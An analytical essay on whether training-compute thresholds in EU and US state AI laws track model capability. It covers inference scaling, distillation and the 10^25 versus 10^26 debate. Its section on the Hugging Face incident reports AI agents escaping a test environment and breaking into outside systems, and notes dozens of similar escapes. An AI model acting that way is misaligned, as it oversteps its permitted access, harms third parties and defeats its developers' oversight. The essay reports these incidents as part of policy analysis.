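This exchange affects how much training compute a developer chooses to use. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 10^21 FLOP to train a model and 100 times as much to run it. If a tenfold increase in training compute makes up for a tenfold cut in running compute, the company can make both changes without users noticing, and its total falls from 101 × 10^21 to 20 × 10^21 FLOP. A company that expects few users has an incentive to train less and use more compute per answer. Two models could therefore perform equally well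 but differ tenfold in training compute because their developers expected different numbers of customers.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides newer data. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement built on such thresholds. He combined published test results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and grouped the models by that compute. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole test, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

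Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude and treats this as the increase in tokens needed to save one order of magnitude of training compute. But 1.6 million is only 14.4 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. A difference of 1.4 would require about 2.8 million tokens.

The correction makes inference a better substitute for training than the analysis reports. If saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, each order of magnitude of inference replaces 1/1.4, or about 0.7, of training, which is almost exactly Ord's rule of thumb. With the corrected figure, it replaces nearly 0.9, so 10,000 times the inference would replace about 3.5 orders of magnitude of training compute instead of 2.9. The analysis therefore gives no reason to think Ord's rate was too high, but it differs from Ord on how far the substitution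 can go.

Neither figure deserves much weight, because both rest on one score on one test. Each group of models spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so two models from groups nominally a factor of 10 apart could differ by a factor of 3 to 30. The training compute of most closed models is also an estimate. Ruiloba Portilla found a rate closer to one for one on a test of reasoning over long documents.

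A token from a smaller model also takes fewer operations, so the number of tokens is not a direct measure of compute. By the standard recipe, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. It could write 14.4 times as many tokens as the larger model for about 4.6 times the compute. But developers often depart from that recipe. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had about nine times the training compute of the smaller gpt-oss-20b, but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters for each token.

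### Where extra tokens stop helping

Ruiloba Portilla looked at results from four tests: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, the long-document test and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. He sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each. In every half-year period he examined, these averages levelled off as token use rose. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget. He concludes that a given amount of training compute limits how much inference can add.

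The results are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. Each band contains different models, so a flat curve doesn't show that any one model had stopped improving. Test scores also can't exceed 100 percent, which flattens any curve near the top. Finally, the data cover single runs of a test, whereas Villalobos and Atkinson had found by far the widest range with repeated attempts and a check on the answers. An attacker who can see at once whether a piece of code works can use a model in that way.

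The limit may also be rising, since the number of tokens at which the best score occurred generally grew over time, except on the long-document test. Ruiloba Portilla says he has too few results to tell whether this also happened among models with the same training compute. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* finds that trading one kind of compute for the other is often useful across a few orders of magnitude, so the effect could be large.

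The two gpt-oss models allow a closer comparison because OpenAI released them together. The larger one scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the test. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks. The larger model generally gained more on harder tests.

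Ruiloba Portilla's comparison suggests that training compute matters more on harder, longer tasks, although he concludes that inference replaces training most effectively there. If the model with more training gains more from each extra token on hard tasks, extra inference widens the gap between the models. This would be somewhat reassuring about the most demanding dangerous abilities, but the comparison covers only two models, which differ in size as well as in training compute, and each slope is drawn through only two points.

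### Does the extra cost last?

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but somebody has to pay for long reasoning every time. Ord later argued that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer answers, so using models would remain costly.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but argues that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27 percent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold per year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost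 $500 two years later.

Ruiloba Portilla's estimate is much higher. He calculated the cost of running a whole index of tests at several levels of performance and found that it fell by a median of 73-fold per year. But a weighted average of the same data gave 32,000-fold, and leaving out one level, which the very expensive o1 had distorted, brought this down to 27-fold, so Epoch AI's range looks safer to rely on.

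Epoch AI's answer to a worry about economics also matters for thresholds. High cost now restricts very heavy inference to a few users. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, a user can buy 100 times as much inference for the original price after two or three years.

That holds only to the extent that better chips and software make the same model cheaper to run. Part of the fall in cost comes from newer models that need fewer tokens, or from small models trained to imitate the reasoning of large ones. Those improvements don't make the older model more capable. Epoch AI also expects that models below some size will lack general abilities however well developers distil them. It adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so benchmark-based measurements may exaggerate the fall in cost.

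### METR's explanation for the missing break

OpenAI's loss broke its trend in early 2026, but Epoch AI's capability index and METR's own did not. METR's note of 5 December attributes the discrepancy to differences in how well models use extra tokens. The size of the break is uncertain, because Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold change but other fits put it between fourfold and tenfold.

According to Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, who wrote the note, think OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between predicting the next token well and making good use of many tokens. Both indices reward both skills, because neither restricts how many tokens a model uses.

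Suppose, to use invented numbers, that until 2025 better prediction added 2 points a year to an index and better use of tokens added 8. If prediction then began adding 7 points a year and token use 3, the index would still rise by 10 points a year, but the loss record would show a sharp break.

This explanation is possible in theory, but it requires one source of progress to slow down just as the other speeds up. That would be quite a coincidence unless OpenAI moved chips and staff from one to the other, which is plausible. Testing old and new models with the same fixed number of tokens would help settle the question.

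Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on most of its measures at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. We would expect this if much of the acceleration depended on giving models plenty of computation at the time of use. Another possible reason, which Epoch AI suggests, is that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions.

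### Training a model on its own reasoning

Ord's argument about developers starts from the fact that a model produces better work when given more time. A developer can train a new model to give the better answers directly, then let the new model reason at length and repeat the process. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

The standard example is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Its model estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. A search program ran the model thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which made AlphaGo Zero play much better. After 25,000 games played this way, DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games. The improved model then guided a new round of searches.

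After 40 days of training and 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero with search had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The model had also learned much of what the search had found, so even without search it was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

A complete count of training compute would include the computation inside such a loop, but not the computation that later users run. The loop could still make thresholds less reliable, because each FLOP might add far more capability than past experience suggests.

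It is much less clear whether the loop works for language models. Most tasks lack a measure of success as definite as winning a game of Go. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to train o3. But in October 2025 he wrote that no lab had yet been seen to use the full loop successfully on language models, and that this was a reason for caution about its usefulness.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from its own long attempts, and its mathematics scores rose fivefold. But its answers grew much longer, whereas the loop is supposed to produce a model that needs less reasoning for the same result. Gains compounded little in smaller experiments. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, its score rose by less than one point. In *ImProver 2*, repeated training on mathematical proofs stopped helping after two or three rounds.

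Some signs suggest that models are doing more with less reasoning. Epoch AI notes that Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned much more concisely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also notes that what models can work out without writing any reasoning appears to be improving exponentially, though it doesn't think reinforcement learning is driving this improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 achieves similar performance with 26 percent fewer compute steps on average. Training the models to be brief could have produced both Sonnet 4's shorter reasoning and Opus 5's fewer steps, without any loop.

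Ruiloba Portilla instead asks what would make the loop affordable. He finds that inference is getting cheaper and that models are shrinking by about 42 percent a year relative to the Chinchilla optimum, as developers train smaller models on more text. Small models lower the cost of generating training data, but developers have a simpler reason to build them. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) calculates the best use of a budget that covers both training and repeated attempts by users, and consistently arrives at a small model trained on much more text than usual, even if nobody uses its output for further training. The trend in model size is therefore poor evidence that companies are running the loop.

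### One training count, many capabilities

AlphaGo Zero's final model played like a human professional without search, and adding search made it far better than any human. Search added more than 2,100 points on the rating scale used for Go, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one of winning. It did so without changing the model's parameters or training compute.

Users of language models now face a similar choice each time they set a budget. Ord observed in early 2025 that OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most inference-time compute. Evaluators have begun to measure directly how performance changes with spending, and a July 2026 survey by Tom Cunningham in METR's *Notes* covers ways to compare AI agents whose performance varies in this way. Such a measure gives a model a curve of results at different prices instead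 of a single score.

Training compute may influence the height of that curve and where it flattens, but the user's spending determines where on it the model operates. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP can go from harmless to dangerous when its user buys a billion tokens instead of a thousand. Ord points out that thresholds are meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects", and a threshold that included inference would have to depend on use. Plutonium inspectors don't face this problem, because the energy that fission can release from eight kilograms doesn't rise with the owner's budget.

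## What do the legal thresholds count, and what do they miss?

Four laws now use training compute to identify the AI models that need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and the California, New York and Illinois laws set theirs at 10^26. The laws also differ on which computation counts toward the total and whose computation counts.

### The European Union's presumption

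The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They have to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

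A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The FLOP count therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case, but the decision is supposed to depend on the model's capability.

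However, the Act measures a model's capability against other models, not against a fixed level of danger. Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could help someone make a biological weapon. Once several newer models are clearly better, its provider has a stronger case that it no longer matches the most advanced ones. The model would still be as useful to the weapon-maker as before, just as eight kilograms of plutonium remain as dangerous after another country acquires eight tonnes.

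The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count training compute. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, providers must include all computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. This covers pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model).

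A model that writes training text is doing inference, so the EU total includes some inference, though only the developer's. When a teacher writes a student's training text, the total includes the compute for running the teacher, but probably not the compute for training the teacher, because that contributes to the student only indirectly. If the teacher in the earlier distillation example had written all of its student's training text, the EU count would still leave out 98 percent of the full total.

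A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The reinforcement learning that raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy fivefold on a mathematics competition took perhaps 2 percent as much compute as pretraining a model of that size. The European Commission intends most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold, so that developers can build on existing models without heavy paperwork. Above it, the duties cover only the modification, not the whole model. This is a sensible way to avoid burdening thousands of small companies, but it rests on the assumption that a small amount of compute makes a small difference.

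The guidelines also use a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission describes this as the typical amount of compute used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the 6ND formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens, slightly more than Meta used for its model with 405 billion parameters. The figure is only indicative, and the guidelines are not an authoritative interpretation of the Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can give.

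### California's wording

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Reinforcement learning can therefore push a model over the threshold even if the usual 6ND estimate puts it well below.

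The definition counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. It doesn't mention synthetic data or a teacher model's compute. A student model trained on a teacher's answers is usually a separate model rather than a modified version of the teacher, so the natural reading is that only the student's own training counts.

A company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. A company that lightly adapts another's frontier model therefore seems to have no duties under the law. A company that has started a large enough run has duties even before the run ends.

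Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

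The legislature knew that the line would miss some models. It found that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation may then be necessary. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill by leaving out foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and replaced it with an annual report with recommendations. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself.

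### New York and Illinois

According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's RAISE Act originally had a compute threshold similar to California's. It was broader than California's law because it also covered distilled models, and narrower because it set a minimum compute cost of $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language.

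The cost minimum would have excluded more models as chips became cheaper, and removing it prevents that. Removing distilled models from the definition, however, narrows the law, because a student model trained with 10^24 FLOP is now excluded no matter how capable its teacher was.

Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, both match California's definition. The three state laws also have broadly similar aims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

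The table sets out what goes into the total under the European and the American definitions.

| Computation | EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Included | Included |
| Reinforcement learning by the developer | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning by another company | That company becomes a provider only above a third of the original compute | That company has duties only if its own compute exceeds 10^26 |
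| Running a teacher to produce training data | Included | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | Probably not included | Not mentioned |
| Inference by users | Not included | Not included |

The laws deal fairly well with the growth of reinforcement learning, which a definition limited to pretraining would have missed. They deal less well with capability that comes from another model, and they leave out what users do with a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* adds that the California and New York laws place duties only on model developers. Someone who builds a scaffold around a finished model is not a developer in this sense, even if the scaffold doubles what the model can do. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

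### The revoked order and its line for biology

The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report large training runs to the US government. No model on the market had crossed that threshold at the time. The Center for Data Innovation names xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first to do so. President Trump had revoked the order by then.

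The order set a second threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. A biology model came under the reporting rule at a thousandth of the compute required for a general one. The lower threshold makes sense because a model that learns only from biological sequences doesn't use compute to learn history or programming, so it may reach a dangerous level of skill in its one field with far less training.

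If so, a FLOP count is a poor guide to danger unless we also know what data the model was trained on. Nuclear safeguards also set different figures for different materials, but physicists can explain from measured constants why those figures should differ. No scaling law yields the factor of a thousand between the order's two thresholds, so the drafters had to use their judgement.

None of the three state laws has a separate threshold for biology. Their definition requires a foundation model to have a broad training dataset and to be "designed for generality of output", so it excludes a model that works only with DNA or proteins, however much compute was used to train it. A model without significant generality may not qualify under the EU's rules for general-purpose models either. These compute thresholds may therefore not apply at all in biology, the domain where the order's drafters wanted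 the lowest threshold. Lawmakers had reasons to concentrate on general models, which most people use and large companies build.

### Does any law attach duties to inference?

In September 2026, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester published *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are in use. Ansari (2026) compares existing rules and finds that every one is triggered by training compute and none imposes obligations on inference. The comparison covers the AI Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice, which is not a statute. It omits California, New York and Illinois.

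Adding the three states doesn't change the finding about triggers, since no user can move a model past any of these thresholds by buying more computation. But Ansari's description of the duties is too broad. Under SB 53, large developers must consider the risks from their own use of frontier models and review their safeguards before using one extensively in-house. The law also requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents, which usually happen while a model is running. The AI Act requires providers to track and report serious incidents. These duties concern use, but they don't depend on how much computation that use involves.

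Some obligations begin before a training run is complete, contrary to Ansari's claim that current rules impose them once it is. An EU provider must notify the Commission when it learns that a run will exceed the compute threshold, and SB 53 covers a developer that has started a run and intends to use enough compute to exceed its threshold.

No law requires a developer to reassess a model because a user runs it for much longer than the developer's tests did. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, and the developer's own framework has to explain how it decides what counts as substantial. A user who gives the model a thousand times as many tokens as the tests did hasn't modified it, so it is legally the same model the developer assessed, even if it completes a task it failed in the tests.

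Ansari lists twenty mechanisms that might fill this gap, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen use technology that a major company already has in commercial production, but the ratings assume a cooperative company and a user with modest skills. None of the mechanisms would be adequate against a capable state running its own models, and fine-tuning can remove the ones built into a model. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

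An older proposal would make cloud companies check who their large customers are, as banks do. Ansari notes that this is easier for training, where a few identifiable customers rent many chips for months. Inference involves a huge number of small requests, many of them sent by programs, and inspecting them intrudes on users' privacy.

### The argument over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for models from large developers. According to 凤凰网, Sam McCandlish argues that a 10^26 threshold alone could miss quite capable models, which fits the disclosure that most of the year's Claude models fell below it. He also wants the rules to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than most developers, so the lower threshold might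 affect it more, which McCandlish considers reasonable.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has been the most prominent critic. In October he objected to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and argued that rich companies could afford compliance more easily than small ones.

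McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakens the first part of this. If some Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the compute set by the proposed line. The largest runs may still be near 10^27, so Sacks could be right about those. But a developer's distance from 10^27 is a poor measure of how far its models are behind the frontier.

The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. The lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's own models, but that doesn't answer the objection, because Anthropic can afford to comply. The burden on startups would depend mostly on the law's other conditions. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a federal law with the same condition would spare most startups the expensive requirements. The law would reach far more companies if a startup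 that adapts someone else's model had to count the original developer's compute as well as its own.

Companies selling in Europe have faced a threshold of 10^25 operations since August 2025, so researchers could study how much it costs smaller firms there. The EU also lets a provider argue that its model is too weak to qualify. California's definition has no such exception, and an American law that lowered the threshold to 10^25 without adding one would be stricter than the EU's in that respect.

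Part of the disagreement is over what the threshold is for. If it is meant to cover only a few leading companies, it has to rise as training runs grow. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and concludes that a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred. If the threshold is instead meant to mark a fixed level of capability, it has to fall as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given capability has halved every eight months since October 2023, what took 10^26 FLOP then would take about 4 × 10^24 now. At the slower rate that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, it would take about 10^25, which is the threshold Anthropic proposes.

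This calculation extends both rates beyond the years they cover, and its agreement with Anthropic's figure may be a coincidence. But it shows how Sacks and McCandlish could accept the same facts and still want to move the threshold in opposite directions. Sacks wants the law to follow the leading companies, while McCandlish worries about models that are capable enough to cause trouble at a level of compute that no longer seems large.

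### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish's main example is an incident earlier in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. He said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the incident outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

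The phrase "reporting threshold" could refer to either of two conditions. If the model was below 10^26, the law merely encouraged OpenAI to report. But a frontier model's developer also has to report only a "critical safety incident", which the AGORA text defines narrowly. It must involve one of the following:

- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's parameters
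- death or injury after the developer loses control of the model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- deception by the model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely

An AI agent that breaks into a company's systems, injures nobody and causes a few million dollars of damage would probably meet none of these conditions unless it had also deceived its developer. If it met none, OpenAI would have had no duty to report, even if training the model had taken 10^27 FLOP, and lowering the threshold to 10^25 would not have changed this. McCandlish may know that the compute threshold was the obstacle, but he says Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so he must be relying on someone else's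 account.

He may have been thinking of *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that California's Government Operations Agency published on 18 November. Governor Newsom had convened outside experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the report as a response to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

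The report recommends that the state set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow. Taken literally, this would include companies that train their models with far less than 10^26 FLOP. Companies would also need independent safety testing during training, development and deployment, which would bring the law closer to the way people use models. The report calls for wider incident reporting, which would help with incidents like the one at Hugging Face, whichever condition had excluded it. The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI to build more powerful versions of itself.

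These recommendations are not law. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January to put them into effect.

SB 53 separately requires the California Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, starting by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no report yet. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, its recommendations must follow any definition in federal law, as far as that suits the purposes of SB 53. If Congress adopted 10^25, the department would therefore have good reason to recommend the same figure.

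The department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A FLOP threshold does well on the first two criteria, because a developer can estimate total training compute from its plans. It does badly on the third as long as companies keep their totals secret.

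## Does the weak link make compute thresholds unfit for use?

Training compute is a rough and unstable guide to what a model can do, and some critics conclude that the law shouldn't rely on it. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A quantity is a fit trigger for legal duties only if it tightly bounds the danger.
2. The mass of fissile material tightly bounds the danger of a nuclear weapon.
3. Training compute does not tightly bound the danger of an AI model.
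4. So compute thresholds are unfit for use.

The conclusion would follow even without the statement about fissile mass. That statement makes it seem reasonable to demand a tight bound by giving an example of one that works.

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, makes a similar argument. Doctors use a threshold for low birth weight, and aviation experts use one for the risk that aircraft will hit obstacles near airports. Cohere argues that these thresholds work because the link between the measure and the harm is clear, well evidenced and direct. It finds no such link between training compute and risk.

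The examples support the demand less well than they seem to. The usual line for low birth weight is 2,500 grams, but a baby of 2,490 grams is in hardly more danger than one of 2,510. Doctors watch a low-weight baby more closely and base treatment on what they find. Nuclear inspectors use the figure of 8 kg of plutonium, itself a convention, in much the same way, since an alarm leads to more checking rather than a penalty. Mass limits only the energy from fission, so even the statement about fissile material needs qualifying.

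The claim that training compute is only weakly linked to danger is largely true. Nobody knows the most a model trained with a given amount of compute can do, especially after someone adds reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's outputs or a better scaffold. The case against compute thresholds therefore depends on whether a threshold needs to put a tight upper bound on capability to be a useful trigger.

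### How good does a filter have to be?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a much looser link is enough. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, but their scheme uses the threshold only to select models for a closer look. A developer above the line notifies the authorities and tests the model, and the test results determine which safeguards the model needs. Most rules on AI would not depend on compute. Pistillo and colleagues take the same view in a law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They describe the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and call for a mechanism to update it.

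Even a fairly weak link can make a filter worth having. Suppose that compute and harm both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.46, the figure from the earlier hypothetical chain, and that officials test the 5 percent of models with the most compute. They would catch about a third of the most dangerous 1 percent of models, more than six times the 5 percent they would catch by testing the same number at random. The filter would still miss about two thirds of these dangerous models, compared with about 7 percent if the correlation were 0.9.

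Officials can also apply this filter before a run begins, when there is no model to test. Some precautions do little good if they start late. If a company waits for worrying test results before it protects a model's parameters from theft, they could be stolen in the meantime. Heim and Koessler would therefore let a compute threshold trigger some safeguards immediately, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. They add that outsiders such as cloud companies could confirm how much compute a developer used without revealing its trade secrets. Pistillo and colleagues also see a use for compute thresholds in ordinary law, where a court might treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

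Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from autumn 2024, defends a two-stage system. Governments would require tests for dangerous capabilities on every model above a compute threshold, but restrict a model only if the tests showed a problem. The article suggests setting the threshold between GPT-4's compute and the compute people then expected for GPT-5. If models above the threshold proved harmless, governments could raise it. Without some filter, every new model would need slow and expensive tests, which large companies could afford more easily than startups.

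This defence relied on the observation that the leading models had consistently used the most training compute. That was reasonable in 2024, but the disclosure about Claude models under 10^26 FLOP makes it doubtful now. Transformer did foresee problems with reasoning models such as o1. It suggested counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference, or extending the tests to any model about as capable as those above the threshold, which it called "a bit of a fudge".

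Extending the tests in this way need not be circular. Officials would need to know a model's capability before deciding whether to test it, but they could estimate it with ordinary benchmarks, which cost far less than a careful study of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They could use a cheap general index to find capable models that the FLOP count had missed, then run the expensive tests on those models.

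Some of Heim and Koessler's advice is out of date. They wanted the law to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute. Reinforcement learning has since exceeded that share, and lawmakers were right to count it. They also thought the exact counting method was not critical while the largest runs grew fourfold each year. At that rate, a twofold error equals only six months of growth. But if developers keep producing leading models somewhat below a fixed threshold, the counting rules can determine whether the law covers those models.

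They wrote that other measures should supplement compute if it became a worse proxy for risk. That now seems to have happened, so their argument no longer supports a law that relies on FLOP alone.

### What the critics got right

Cohere's primer draws on a 2024 essay by Sara Hooker, who then led the company's research lab. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised some relevant problems but was not careful enough about what a threshold can and should do. More than two years later, there is evidence on several of the primer's predictions.

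Cohere expected a growing number of models far below a threshold to be more capable than models above it, yet receive less scrutiny. This has largely happened. OpenAI's o3 beat GPT-4.5, which had a much larger pretraining run, and some Claude models advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP.

Cohere's evidence at the time was weaker than the prediction. Its chart compares models by number of parameters, and one of its examples is that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model more than 22 times as large. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, training Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and training Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24, so the gap in compute was only about fivefold.

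The primer was partly wrong about timing. It said that probably no existing model met the thresholds, and warned that regulators would overlook risks from models already in use. The same month, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with almost four times the compute of the European threshold. The primer's claim held for the American threshold of 10^26 until Grok 3 appeared in early 2025.

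Cohere also warned that thresholds would encourage developers to game them instead of reducing risk. This is hard to check, because outsiders can't easily distinguish a company that keeps its runs small to avoid a law from one that trains efficiently. The small Claude runs are poor evidence of gaming, since Anthropic itself disclosed that they were small and has asked for a lower threshold.

More training compute still usually brings more capability. More pretraining lifted GPT-4.5 above GPT-4o, and over long periods compute has explained most of the improvement at the frontier. The primer's broadest objection is that this link may be unreliable, and it mentions research in which performance fell as training compute grew. Those cases remain exceptions. The critics were right that other factors can outweigh compute when officials compare two particular models, but they had much less evidence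 that compute had stopped helping.

The two sides recommend more similar policies than their arguments suggest. Cohere asks policymakers to consider thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting compute, and alternative or additional measures. Heim and Koessler also want thresholds to be updated and used with other measures. The two sides disagree mainly about whether officials should continue to look at compute first.

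### When a threshold becomes a prohibition

A compute threshold used as a filter can be worthwhile even if it misses some dangerous models, because officials can look for those in other ways. A threshold used as the main barrier against a catastrophe has to meet a much higher standard. In 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI proposed an international agreement under which states would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training above 10^23. The 10^24 limit is about a thirty-eighth of the compute Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B.

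In *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, Barnett (2026) examines what could make such an agreement unworkable. Under the agreement, states would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and let other states verify compliance. People could keep using existing models, on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor.

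For a training threshold to work under this plan, two conditions must hold:

- Advanced models must require large, monitored groups of chips to train.
- Models that developers can train below the threshold must not be dangerous.

McCandlish's disclosure bears mainly on whether models below the threshold are safe. A run of 10^26 FLOP still needs a very large number of chips, which inspectors could look for. But a prohibition set at 10^26 would have allowed most of the year's Claude models. MIRI's limit is a hundred times lower, which leaves a margin, though nobody has shown how large that margin needs to be.

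Better algorithms reduce that margin every year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a catastrophically dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train today, it would take only 10^24 FLOP after a little over four years at the slowest rate, or after less than 14 months at the fastest. Most of the pretraining estimates discussed earlier are near or below the bottom of Barnett's range, but they don't include progress made in 2026.

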